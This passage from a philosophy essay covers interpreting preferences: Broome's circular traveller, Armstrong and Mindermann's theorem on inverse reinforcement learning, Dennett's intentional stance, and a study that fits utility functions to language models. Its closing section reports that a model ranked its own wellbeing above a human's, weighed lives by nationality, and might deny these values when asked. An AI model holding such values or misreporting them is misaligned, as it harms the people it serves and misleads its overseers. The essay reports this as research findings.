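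Williams can accept most of these examples. No reasonable interpretation fits the behavior of the man at the stove well, so the interpreter gives him an unreasonable one. Ingrid is different because the ordinary and bubble interpretations fit her equally well, and something else has to decide between them. The objection is more serious if an interpreter may accept a somewhat worse fit to make someone more reasonable, since the interpreter could then credit an amoral person with scruples she doesn't have.

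### Perception or feeling instead

Chalmers also thinks that Williams could break the tie without appealing to reasons. Williams already assumes that perception has content. Suppose Ingrid can see for 100 metres and perceives some things as a metre apart. If her concept of a metre takes its content from these perceptions, she can use it to think about something 200 metres away, outside her bubble. With this and other concepts, such as those of colour, she could have definite beliefs about distant things. This account would also remove one motive for a presumption against worthless goals, because what she wanted would depend on the concepts in her desires and not on whether the desires were sensible.

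Williams replies that perception may not be enough to fix the content of "a metre apart". Another relation could match being a metre apart everywhere inside the bubble but differ from it outside. A perceptual state that has the function of detecting one relation seems to have the function of detecting the other as well. We can't appeal to evolution to distinguish them, because we can stretch the bubble to include everywhere that Ingrid's ancestors lived. Williams admits that a more detailed theory of perception might solve the problem, but he chooses to assume less about perception and use reasons to settle what it leaves open.

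Pautz agrees with Williams that reasons help determine what we believe and want, but thinks many of those reasons come from conscious experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* credits him with describing such theories in 2013 as putting consciousness first. When Sally looks at a tomato, it consciously appears to her that something round is there. For Pautz, that appearance gives her reason to believe that something round is there, whatever the biological function of her brain state. Similarly, a horrible pain gives her reason to want it to stop, and the best interpretation will tend to ascribe that desire to her.

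In response, Williams imagines an exact duplicate of Sally that comes into existence by chance in a world with no other living things. Its experience might feel just like hers, but he denies that this would give it any reason to believe there was a tomato in front of it. He thinks we have reasons for belief only as part of a system that has the function of producing true beliefs, and the duplicate has no functions because it has no history. He admits that he finds it hard not to think of its experience as about something red, and that he has no theory of conscious experience to offer.

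This reply concerns reasons for belief, but the reasons that matter for strange preferences are reasons for desire. Pautz had also complained that Williams says little about where these come from. If they come from feelings, a creature that was delighted by mud could have good reason to want it, and an interpreter should not hesitate to ascribe that desire. Feelings are less help with Ingrid, whose own comfort gives her no obvious reason to care about a cousin she will never meet. To explain why she wants him to be warm, Pautz would need to add a reason that doesn't depend on how she feels, or find one in her sympathy for him.

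## A traveller whose preferences seem to go in a circle

Ingrid's concern for postboxes, the Monday wish and a basic craving for mud are all strange but coherent. In each case, it seemed that an interpreter could check whether the wants were coherent before considering whether they were reasonable. An example in John Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) suggests that we can't tell whether wants are coherent without some view about what it is reasonable to want.

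*Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović 2024) describes a man called Maurice, who is choosing between staying at home, visiting Rome and going mountaineering. He would choose home over Rome because cities bore him, and Rome over mountaineering because mountaineering frightens him. But if the choice were between home and mountaineering, he would go mountaineering, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home.

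The traveller prefers home to Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to home. These preferences run in a circle, so no utility function over the three outcomes can represent them.

But Maurice doesn't sound confused. He can say that we have run together two outcomes that he cares about differently: staying at home after turning down Rome, and staying at home after turning down the mountains. If we separate them, it is easy to find numbers that fit:

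| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| Home, after turning down Rome | 3 |
| Rome | 2 |
| Mountaineering | 1 |
| Home, after turning down the mountains | 0 |

Each of his three choices now goes to the outcome with the higher number, and the circle has gone. (We don't need to divide Rome as well, because Maurice thinks that choosing Rome over the mountains is cultured rather than cowardly.)

People often have good reason to redescribe outcomes like this. *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin 2021) discusses an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A woman would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but when he offers her a choice of tea or cocaine, she stays away. Although she doesn't want the cocaine, she learns from the offer that he keeps it in the house, and tea with someone who does that is a different outcome from the tea she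 would have accepted.

### If every difference counts

The trouble is that we can do this for anyone. Suppose an agent chooses once from each pair of options and is never indifferent. With three options there are three pairs, so there are eight possible records of her choices, and the two that run in a circle violate transitivity. With four options, 40 of the 64 possible records violate it.

If we describe each option partly by what she turned down to get it, each outcome can occur in only one choice. For example, "home after turning down Rome" can occur only in the choice between home and Rome. We can then fit whatever she did by giving a utility of 1 to each outcome she chose and 0 to each one she rejected, so transitivity rules out none of the eight records and none of the 64.

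Filipović gives the example of Herb, who buys shares only to make money. Herb picks Fiat over Renault, Renault over Volkswagen and Volkswagen over Fiat, because he has strong feelings about these match-ups. Unlike Maurice's preferences, his do seem circular. Yet if we divide "Fiat" into "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen", his preferences are as transitive as Maurice's.

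Broome used this result against the moderate Humean view of rationality. In this debate, Humeans agree with David Hume that no preference is irrational on its own, not even a preference for the destruction of the world over a scratched finger. Moderate Humeans add that some preferences are irrational in combination, for example when they are intransitive, while extreme Humeans add no such constraint. But if we may divide outcomes without limit, no combination of choices is intransitive, and the moderate view rules out nothing that the extreme view allows.

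### Which differences count

Broome, who had also discussed Maurice in *Weighing Goods* (1991), concluded that some differences between outcomes must not count. He proposed that we treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Alternatively, we can divide outcomes as finely as we like but require people to be indifferent between any two that don't differ in this way.

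Suppose that what Maurice turned down gives him no reason to value staying at home more or less. If we merge the two ways of staying at home into one outcome, his preferences are circular again. If we treat them as separate outcomes but require him to be indifferent between them, they must have the same utility. But he chooses one of them over Rome and mountaineering over the other, so he is irrational either way.

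Broome thought that Maurice might well be rational. If it really is cowardly to stay at home after turning down the mountains, that makes the outcome worse, and Maurice may prefer staying at home when it isn't cowardly to staying at home when it is. Herb has no such excuse if only the return on his money matters, since a Fiat share pays the same whatever else he could have bought.

A Humean cannot accept these rational requirements of indifference, because they are substantive constraints. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) quotes Broome as saying that such a principle "denies that certain specific preferences are rational".

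It may be hard to say what the requirements are. Filipović changes the story so that cowardice isn't involved. If Maurice stayed at home, he would watch a documentary about mountains, and he would feel silly doing that after refusing to climb one. To decide whether feeling silly makes the outcome worse in the way that cowardice does, we would have to decide whether it is reasonable for Maurice to mind, which is what the rule was meant to determine. And if silliness counts, it is not clear why Herb's hatred of buying Fiat when he could have had Volkswagen shouldn't count too.

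This is a fair complaint about a theory of rationality, but we still need some rule about which differences count. Without one, the requirement again forbids nothing.

### Finding a pattern in what someone does

Broome was asking what Maurice may rationally prefer, while an interpreter wants to know what Maurice does prefer. People can have preferences they ought not to have, so we need a further step to get from Broome's argument to a limit on which preferences we can ascribe.

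In *Natural Reasons* (1989), Susan Hurley (not the Hurley who wrote about Davidson's debt to Anscombe) argued that an interpreter cannot find a formal pattern such as transitivity in someone's choices without some limits on what that person may want. Whether the choices show the pattern depends on which options we count as the same, and that depends on which differences could matter to the person. She connected this with Wittgenstein's discussion of rules, the source of the puzzle about adding and quadding. Any series of choices fits some set of coherent preferences, just as any series of answers fits some rule.

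Last summer Maurice went to Rome instead of the mountains. It seems reasonable to expect him to do so again this summer, provided we assume that he doesn't care, for its own sake, whether the year is odd-numbered or the guidebook is blue. If these things might matter to him as much as cowardice does, an interpreter can infer nothing about this summer's choice from last summer's. We rarely notice that we are making these assumptions about what he wants.

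But the interpreter can make do with weaker assumptions than Broome's. In the story about the documentary, he doesn't need to know whether feeling silly is a good reason to go mountaineering. Under Richard Grandy's principle of humanity, it is enough that a person with Maurice's temperament might mind feeling silly. The interpreter can also presume that Maurice doesn't care about the colour of the guidebook, and drop the presumption if Maurice keeps cancelling his holidays when the new edition turns out to be red.

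Suppose rationality requires indifference about guidebook colours. If we count a trip with a blue guidebook and the same trip with a red one as different outcomes, we can say that Maurice prefers blue and is irrational. If we count them as the same outcome, we can't ascribe that preference to him at all, since nobody can prefer an outcome to itself. Merging the outcomes would turn a claim about what it is rational to want into a ban on certain interpretations. The argument gives us no reason to go that far, because requiring indifference stops transitivity from being empty just as well.

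### Letting the agent decide

A Humean might agree that we need a limit on dividing outcomes but say that the agent's own concerns can set it. We may divide "home" in two if, and only if, Maurice in fact cares about the difference. This seems to avoid any judgement about what he should care about.

According to Mamou, Pettit (1991), in *Decision Theory and Folk Psychology*, held that people are moved by the properties of an outcome rather than by the outcome as a whole. For example, John wants to go to the cinema, but going will disappoint his mother, who hoped to spend the evening with him. He likes one property of the outcome and dislikes another. If we know which properties matter to John, we can count outcomes as the same when they are alike in all those properties. But decision theory starts from attitudes to outcomes and doesn't specify which properties matter. Pettit concluded that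 it has to rely on folk psychology.

In a 1996 paper on rational preference, James Dreier proposed asking Maurice whether he goes mountaineering because of how that choice relates to the alternative of staying at home. If he doesn't care about this, or hadn't noticed that his preferences ran in a circle, they are irrational after all. If he does care, he must have some further preferences. He would rather stay home, having turned down Rome, than go to Rome, and he would rather go to Rome than go mountaineering. So he must also prefer staying home, having turned down Rome, to going mountaineering.

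Maurice can never act on this last preference, because if he could go mountaineering, staying at home would mean turning it down. But Dreier thought Maurice could imagine staying at home without cowardice and ask himself whether he would prefer that to climbing. If he would still rather climb, his preferences are circular even after "home" has been divided, so transitivity still rules out some combinations of preferences.

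Filipović objects that this test doesn't rule out enough, since Herb could pass it too. He would have to prefer Fiat-when-the-alternative-is-Renault to Volkswagen, and someone with his feelings easily might. A Humean could reply that Herb is merely odd. The more pressing problem for an interpreter is how to find out whether Maurice or Herb has these further preferences at all.

In *Ethics out of Economics*, Broome (1999) adopts a definition common among economists: a person prefers A to B if she would choose A given a choice between them. That definition doesn't help with two options that nobody could ever have to choose between. We could ask Maurice which he would prefer, but a radical interpreter doesn't yet know what his words mean.

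### The same choices for different reasons

In an example of Mamou's, Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice. She prefers mountaineering to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. But she prefers home to Rome, because being in Italy makes her homesick when she knows she could have stayed at home.

Mauricette fails the test we gave Maurice. She would rather go skiing than stay at home, whatever else she had turned down. Mamou concludes that someone can have reasonable preferences without passing the test. He accepts that Dreier could also ask about other comparisons, but thinks this would demand too much of the agent.

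Dividing an outcome would also work for Mauricette, though, if we knew to divide Rome rather than home. We could then assign a utility of 3 to Rome after turning down the mountains, 2 to mountaineering, 1 to home and 0 to Rome after turning down home. These numbers fit all her choices, and she could well have the further preferences they require. But we can't tell from the three choices alone that we should divide home for Maurice and Rome for Mauricette. We have to know already that he worries about cowardice and she gets homesick.

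Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which Davidson used, might seem to avoid this difficulty because it lets us describe an outcome as coarsely or finely as we like. In that theory, the utility of staying at home is an average over the ways in which it could come about. Suppose Maurice thinks that if he stays at home, he is equally likely to have turned down Rome or the mountains. Using the numbers in the table, the news that he will stay at home has a utility of

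0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5

This puts home below Rome and above mountaineering, so his preferences among the three undivided outcomes do not run in a circle. He still stays at home when the alternative is Rome, because he knows he isn't turning down the mountains, which makes staying at home worth 3. But we can calculate the average only because we know that cowardice matters to him. Mamou likewise finds that moving to Jeffrey's theory does not settle the question about Maurice.

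Mamou's own defence of the moderate Humean is that decision theory was never meant to answer this question, because it assumes a description that includes everything the agent cares about. Maurice is irrational if the description with three outcomes is complete, but not if the one with four is. Determining which description is right would require a separate theory, which Mamou calls for but does not supply. This defence may rescue the moderate Humean within decision theory, but it doesn't help interpreters, because a complete description of what Maurice cares about is most of what they are trying to discover.

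He could try to avoid the question by refusing to divide outcomes. Filipović suggests that we count as outcomes only things that people can choose or exchange regardless of the alternatives, such as a trip to Rome. An argument for transitivity that Davidson helped to devise in 1955 uses outcomes of this kind. Suppose Maurice has booked a mountaineering holiday. He pays £10 to exchange it for Rome and another £10 to exchange Rome for staying at home. Then someone offers him the mountaineering holiday again, and he pays a third £10 to take it, so as not to be a coward. He now has the holiday he started with and is £30 poorer.

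Broome thought this was no evidence that Maurice was irrational. In his view, the trader's offer of the mountains turns a pleasant week at home into a shameful one, which is like stealing Maurice's shirt and selling it back to him. Filipović denies that the trader has an unfair advantage, but he also thinks preferences like Maurice's can be perfectly reasonable, so he gives up the idea that rationality always requires transitivity. On this view, Maurice's dislike of cowardice is one of his reasons for choosing, not part of the description of what he chooses. But an interpreter who wants to predict what Maurice will do next still has to discover those reasons.

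### What the interpreter has to assume

So the Humean replies do need an interpreter who knows something about the agent's concerns. This is not yet a fatal objection, because the interpreter could work out Maurice's concerns at the same time as the outcomes those concerns distinguish, as in Elliott's defence of Lewis.

Maurice's choices in other situations could help explain his preferences. Suppose he has just come back from a much harder climb, so that nobody could call him a coward for resting. If he now stays at home rather than going mountaineering, that is some evidence that he was worried about cowardice before. Mauricette, who loves skiing, would probably go. But Maurice's staying at home is evidence only if we assume that the recent climb made the difference, and not the date or the guidebook.

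A Humean could justify that assumption by appealing to simplicity. Twenty possible holidays make 190 pairs. An interpretation on which Maurice dislikes boredom, danger and cowardice might predict his choice in every pair from what the holidays are like. Listing a separate preference for each pair would take 190 entries and wouldn't predict his choices about a twenty-first holiday. The simpler interpretation is better, and a Humean can say so without claiming that boredom, danger and cowardice are bad.

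This seems to be the Humean's best answer, but it needs more than coherence. Simplicity depends on which distinctions we start with, as Goodman's "grue" showed. If a language had one short word for staying at home after turning down Rome and another for staying at home after turning down the mountains, preferences like Herb's would be easy to state in it. An interpreter who relies on simplicity therefore needs something like Lewis's presumption against arbitrary exceptions. That constraint is substantive but mild, since it doesn't require anyone's wants to be worthwhile.

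It also allows some very odd travellers. Suppose Maurice's neighbour always chooses the place highest above sea level, for no further reason. His home is at 5 metres, his hotel in Rome would be at 20 and the mountain hut is at 3,000, so he prefers the hut to Rome and Rome to home. His utility function could be his altitude in metres. We don't have to divide any outcomes to make his choices transitive, and he makes no arbitrary exceptions.

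We could object to this interpretation if rationality required the neighbour to be indifferent to height. Perhaps it does, but Maurice's case shows only that an interpreter has to presume indifference to some differences, not that height is one of them. Someone who thinks it is needs a separate argument that height is not worth wanting for its own sake. Even then, we might have to give up the presumption if, over a few summers, we saw the neighbour turn down beach holidays and ask for the top bunk on the night train.

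## A person modelled as pursuing any reward whatever

Maurice's interpreter had to work out which differences between outcomes mattered to Maurice, but assumed that he chose what he preferred. People often fail to do this because they forget things, give in to temptation or misjudge odds, so an interpreter also has to work out how good a person is at getting what she wants. If we can revise our view of her competence as freely as our view of her wants, we may be able to interpret her as wanting anything whatever.

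Engineers have a practical interest in this problem. In inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, they infer what people want from what they do, often so that a machine can take over or help with a task. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is its largest application, in which Google Maps used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Economists use similar methods, for example to predict how Danes would respond to a lower tax on new cars. Researchers in both fields usually assume that people are rational, apart from random noise. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what we could infer without that assumption.

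The model describes a person using a policy, a reward function and a planner. Her policy is what she would do in every possible situation. The reward function represents what she wants by assigning a number to each action in each situation. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, so it includes all her intelligence, biases and lapses.

Suppose that every Friday Petra can either buy a lottery ticket or keep her money, and she always buys the ticket. Here are three ways to explain this:

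| Planner | Reward for buying | Reward for keeping the money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Buys |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Buys |
| Indifferent: buys, whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Buys |

With the rational planner, Petra wants the ticket and buys it. With the anti-rational planner, she would rather keep her money but always does the opposite of what she wants. With the indifferent planner, she wants nothing and buys tickets without any aim.

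Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because we can always choose a planner that ignores the reward function and produces the policy. So we could say that Petra cares only about saucers of mud, and that her planner makes her buy lottery tickets whatever she cares about.

Watching Petra for longer would not help, because the theorem already assumes that we know her whole policy, including what she would do in situations that never arise. In Lewis's exchange of worlds, people still choose sensibly given their beliefs and values. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that requirement, so they don't need to give Petra strange beliefs.

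This matters to anyone who builds a machine to help Petra. The machine's regret is the gap between how well it serves her and how well it could have served her. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result to show that, whatever the machine does, its regret will be at least half the worst possible under some reward function that fits her behaviour. A machine that tosses a coin to decide whether to buy her a ticket has, on average, exactly half the worst possible regret, whether she wants tickets or hates them.

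### The simplest explanation

An interpreter could again choose the simplest interpretation, an approach that helped with Maurice. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something.

Suppose the shortest program for Petra's whole policy is a million bits long. Any planner and reward function that explain her policy must together take up at least about a million bits, because we could turn them into a program for the policy by adding one short instruction to apply the planner to the reward function. We can construct the indifferent interpretation by taking the program for the policy, adding a few hundred bits that mean "do this whatever the reward", and setting every reward to zero. So no other interpretation can be more than a few hundred bits simpler than this one.

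We can build two more degenerate interpretations that are just as simple. On one, Petra gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever her policy prescribes and 0 for anything else, and her planner takes the highest immediate reward. The other reverses both the rewards and the planner. We can reverse any interpretation this way by adding two minus signs. If Petra wants to be rich and overrates her chances of winning, there is an almost equally simple interpretation on which she wants to be poor and is bad at it in the corresponding way.

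A program's length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible interpretation was a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to languages in which basic steps like these are short. They consider counting running time as well as length, but the indifferent planner runs about as fast as the policy itself. Another suggestion was to require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. That would exclude all three degenerate interpretations, but we could get round it by using one of them for some situations and another for the rest.

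So the degenerate interpretations are about as simple as any. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible interpretation is much more complex, partly because human biases are very detailed. In one experiment, people's offers for goods varied with the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's wants and biases would have to include the size of every such effect. They add that people disagree about what is rational, and sometimes change their minds in response to argument, so any particular account contains many arbitrary choices.

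These reasons are not conclusive, because a complex interpretation could be the shortest way to generate a complex policy. The shortest program that generates a long table of tides probably describes the Sun and Moon, even though neither appears in the table. If Petra's brain contains something like goals and a way of pursuing them, the shortest program that generates her policy might describe those. The degenerate interpretations would then contain that program and be slightly longer than the sensible one.

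A slight difference in complexity could be enough to favour one interpretation over another. When people use Kolmogorov complexity to assign probabilities, each extra bit usually halves the probability, so ten extra bits make an interpretation about a thousand times less likely. But switching to another reasonable description language could easily add or remove ten bits. It would be odd if whether Petra wanted to be rich or poor depended on which language we chose.

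### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an interpreter needs normative assumptions, which observation can't supply, about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They compare their conclusion with David Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. Since people often agree about what someone else wants, they must already share some assumptions of this kind.

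The principle of charity is one such assumption. If we require Petra to be mostly rational, we can reject the anti-rational and indifferent planners. But she is perfectly rational if we interpret her as being rewarded for doing whatever she does. To reject that interpretation, we need the broader form of charity, which also covers wants. It counts against the interpretation because people have no obvious reason to want to follow their own policies for their own sake.

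The choice of assumptions can have large practical consequences. Suppose a screen in a shop learns to show Petra pictures that make her buy ten tickets. We could say that she wants ten tickets whenever she sees such pictures, and the screen has helped her. Or we could say that she only ever wanted one, and the screen has manipulated her. Both interpretations predict the same purchases.

In *Preferences as an instinctive stance*, Armstrong draws the stronger conclusion that ascribing preferences to an agent is a way of seeing it that we adopt for some purpose, and that its having those preferences is not a fact about the world. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had proposed treating things as rational agents to predict them, but Armstrong wants to know people's preferences in order to satisfy them. He thinks humans find it easy to work out what others prefer because they model other people on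 themselves, which is close to Richard Grandy's account. A superintelligent AI that could predict everyone perfectly might still conclude that humans were fully rational, and Armstrong says that "it would not be wrong".

An interpretationist does not have to agree. If charity is part of what it is to want something, as Lewis thought, then an AI that ignored charity would be wrong about what Petra wants, however well it predicted her behaviour. The theorem rules out only the claim that her policy alone settles what she wants.

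### Looking inside and asking

Lewis's interpreter knew all the physical facts, not just what a person would do. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example of how this could help. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Bob can beat it only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his manner that he will probably win.

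If Alice were a computer program, we could look at the code. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above a half. The other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below a half. Reading the code seems to settle what she wants, provided the number labelled "chance of winning" represents that chance.

But that proviso brings back the question of what makes an inner state represent one thing rather than another. Chalmers points out that interpreters of AI systems, unlike interpreters of Karl or Petra, can know nearly everything about the computations involved, but would still need a theory to answer that question.

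We could also ask Petra whether she approves of buying the tickets. In a comment on Armstrong's *Learning human preferences* (2020), Sammy Martin suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. If Petra winces at her drawer full of old tickets, that may be a sign that buying them was a mistake by her own standards. Martin's method assumes that people have the same wants when they act as when they approve, but different biases.

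*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) relies on a similar assumption. Its robot asks a person to demonstrate a task again while paying attention to a feature she may have neglected. It then treats her as more reliable about that feature than before, but assumes she still wants the same things.

Armstrong doubts that words are enough, because an interpreter without normative assumptions could treat everything Petra says as more behaviour to predict, like the speeches of a dishonest politician. He hopes that a machine could learn to tell biases from preferences using a few labelled examples, and then learn more from psychology books and novels. But he acknowledges that the two may be too entangled for this to work. For instance, paying more for chocolate because of an irrelevant number looks formally very similar to having a taste for it.

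### If we know how she plans

Most research avoids the theorem by assuming a particular planner, usually a noisily rational one, which takes better actions more often. In a common version, if buying a ticket is better than keeping the money by an amount *d*, Petra buys *e*^*d* times as often as she doesn't. If she buys on three Fridays out of four, *d* is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. If the rewards were reversed, this planner would buy on only one Friday in four, and if they were all zero, on two.

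This rules out the anti-rational and indifferent interpretations, but it doesn't settle why Petra sometimes keeps her money. Rawat and Rust explain that economists use the same formula but assume that people always choose what is best for them, and that observers can't see everything that affects the choice. For an economist, Petra may have been right to skip a Friday because she was short of change.

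*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel, warns that "reward" can mean different things in two methods that produce the same policy. It adds that if we leave something out of our description of the situation, we may attribute its effects to the rewards we infer. If Petra skips some Fridays because she wrongly believes the kiosk is shut, and we leave out that belief, we will conclude that she is less keen on tickets than she is.

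More ambiguity appears when one choice leads to another. Suppose Petra has to walk from home to the square and then to the kiosk, where buying a ticket ends the trip. Each reward counts for 0.9 times as much if it comes one stage later. These two sets of rewards explain her behaviour equally well:

| Petra's move | Ordinary interpretation | Odd interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at home | 0 | 0 |
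| Walks from home to the square | 0 | 9 |
| Waits in the square | 0 | −1 |
| Goes home from the square | 0 | −10 |
| Goes to the kiosk and buys a ticket | 10 | 0 |

Setting out for the kiosk is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 on the ordinary interpretation and 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9 on the odd one. On the odd interpretation, Petra enjoys arriving in the square and doesn't care about tickets, but she buys one because she dislikes hanging around or turning back.

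This kind of change is called potential shaping. We choose a number for each place, then add to each move's reward 0.9 times the number for the place it leads to and subtract the number for the place it leaves. In the example, the square's number is 10 and the others are 0. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows why some freedom of this sort is unavoidable. If there are *n* situations with *k* actions in each, the interpreter has to find *n* × *k* rewards, but the policy supplies only *n* × (*k* − 1) independent probabilities, which leaves *n* numbers free. If we choose them so that every situation has an overall value of zero, the rewards depend only on how likely Petra is to take each action, so even with a fixed planner we can say that she wants to do whatever she usually does.

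Closing the kiosk would not help us choose between the two interpretations in the table. The ordinary Petra would get nothing from walking to the square. The odd Petra would get 9 for arriving and lose 1 at every later stage. These losses add up to 0.9 × 10 = 9, so she would also get nothing overall. But if Petra became less patient, and each reward counted for only half as much one stage later, the odd interpretation would make the walk worth 9 − 0.5 × 2 = 8, so she would stand in the square even though the kiosk was shut.

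Cao and colleagues prove that observing someone act on the same rewards with two different levels of patience, or in sufficiently different environments, can determine those rewards up to a constant, which does not affect her choices. They assume that rewards depend on where she is and what she does there, not on where she ends up. Without that assumption, changing the environment cannot distinguish rewards that differ only by potential shaping, as the closed kiosk shows.

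It may also be hard to find one person with two levels of patience. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an exact condition under which observing two people would work instead, but the two must want the same things. That is an assumption about people's wants, much like Lewis's requirement that Karl should share our basic values.

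Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let rewards depend on results as well, which adds another ambiguity. Suppose a ticket has a one in 1,000 chance of winning. Petra might value winning at 1,000 and losing at 0, or she might value having a ticket at 1 whether or not it wins. She might also value losing at about 1.001 and winning at 0. In each case a ticket is worth 1 to her on average, so we can't tell from her purchases whether she wants to win or to lose.

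They prove that, for a noisily rational planner in a known environment, potential shaping and this reshuffling of rewards among results are the only ambiguities left. Neither matters while the environment stays the same, because all the remaining reward functions rank policies in the same order. (A perfectly rational Petra would tell us less, since we would see only what she liked best and usually couldn't rank the rest.) But if the chance of winning doubles, a ticket is worth 2 to someone who wants to win and slightly less than 1 to someone who wants to lose. Skalse and Abate show that inferred rewards aren't guaranteed to carry over even to a slightly different environment.

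The method can also fail if we are wrong about the planner. It can tolerate a mistake about how noisy Petra's choices are, but a tiny mistake about how she discounts the future can lead it to infer rewards almost unrelated to her true ones. Since no simple model of human planning is exactly right, Skalse and Abate recommend caution about using these methods to find out what people want.

Later work has made the methods more efficient and more general without removing these limits. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), no amount of behavioural data alone can rule out potential shaping. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result to many more situations and notes that rewards on paths a person never takes are also unconstrained. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) learns from several imperfect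 people, but needs further constraints to exclude a reward function that makes everything equally good.

Other researchers choose among the remaining reward functions. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) picks one by convention, which makes the answer unique but gives us no reason to think it describes what the person wants. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for patterns such as sparsity, meaning that most rewards are zero. Sparsity would favour the ordinary interpretation of Petra's walk, which has one non-zero reward, over the odd one, which has three. So simplicity can help us choose between interpretations once we have settled how she plans.

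None of these assumptions requires Petra's goals to be worthwhile. If she crossed the square every Friday to buy a saucer of mud, the same methods would assign a high reward to buying mud. An assumption about how she plans therefore excludes most of the bizarre wants that the theorem allows, but not because they are bizarre. Without such an assumption, we would have no more reason to say that she wants a lottery ticket than that she wants mud.

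But we can't tell from this whether Petra buys the ticket to win or to lose. If the odds never change, we have to rely on what people usually want from a lottery. A machine that we had built to assume this would report that Petra wants to win. It would probably be right, but its conclusion would come partly from the assumption we had built in.

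## Language models whose choices fit a utility function

Daniel Dennett thought that people make assumptions like these about machines all the time, and that they are often right to. He called this the intentional stance. We treat a system as rational and ask what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose. Then we predict that it will do whatever would get it what it wants if its beliefs were true. If the predictions keep succeeding, we keep the interpretation. Dennett thought there was no deeper fact about whether the system really has those beliefs and desires.

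One of Dennett's examples, in "Intentional Systems" (1971), was a chess-playing computer. A woman playing against it can't follow its electronics and probably hasn't read its program. But when she attacks its rook, she can predict that it will move or defend the rook by assuming that it knows the rules, has noticed the threat and wants to win. It doesn't seem to want anything else, such as to end a boring game or let a child win.

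Can we already properly ascribe an inhuman final goal here? According to Lederman and Mahowald's *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, interpretationists want an explanation that uses beliefs and desires to be accurate, to make predictions in many different circumstances, and to make predictions that are easy to work out. We can't usefully say that an apple falls because it wants to, since we can't tell in advance when it will have this desire. A desire to win is a much better explanation of the chess program's moves, because it helps us predict them even in positions that nobody has seen before.

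Many people want to win at chess, so a chess program's desire to win is inhuman only in that it has no others. Davidson might have denied that the program had thoughts, since it shares so few of our beliefs and values. Dennett's form of charity is more lenient, because the interpreter ascribes the desires a system ought to have given its purpose.

In Dennett's method, the purpose a machine was built for is only a starting point, and the method can lead us to ascribe to the machine a goal that its maker never intended and that few people share. Suppose a programmer leaves a minus sign out of a game-playing program, so that it always plays the move it rates worst. Its maker meant it to win, but we will predict its moves much better if we say that it wants to lose. We could say instead that it wants to win and is wrong about every move, but that would mean ascribing an enormous number of mistakes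 to it.

The chess program's preferences are only about chess. Language models can answer questions about almost anything, so researchers can look for a much wider range of preferences in them.

### Ranking five hundred outcomes

A language model is a program that predicts which token, a word or part of a word, will come next in a text. Developers train it on an enormous amount of human writing, then usually train it to be a helpful assistant. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 of these models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. One outcome was that the model received a pet parrot, and another was that AIs gained the legal right to own property. The model had to reply with just "A" or "B". Models often give different answers to the same question, so the researchers repeated each question and swapped the order of the options.

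They then looked for utilities that would predict the answers. In their statistical model, the utility of an outcome varies from one occasion to the next around an average, following a bell curve. The probability of choosing outcome X over outcome Y is

Φ((average of X − average of Y) / √(variance of X + variance of Y))

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. If X has an average of 1, Y has an average of 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the number in brackets is 1, and the language model should choose X about 84 per cent of the time. If the averages are equal, it should choose each outcome half the time.

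The utilities predicted the answers of larger models better than those of smaller ones. The largest models had circular preferences in fewer than one in a hundred sets of three outcomes, whereas random answers would produce them in a quarter. The larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility, even when they had to estimate the probabilities themselves, as with an election. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

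Some of the rankings were disturbing. OpenAI's GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as highly as ten American lives. It ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny valuing one country's people above another's if asked directly.

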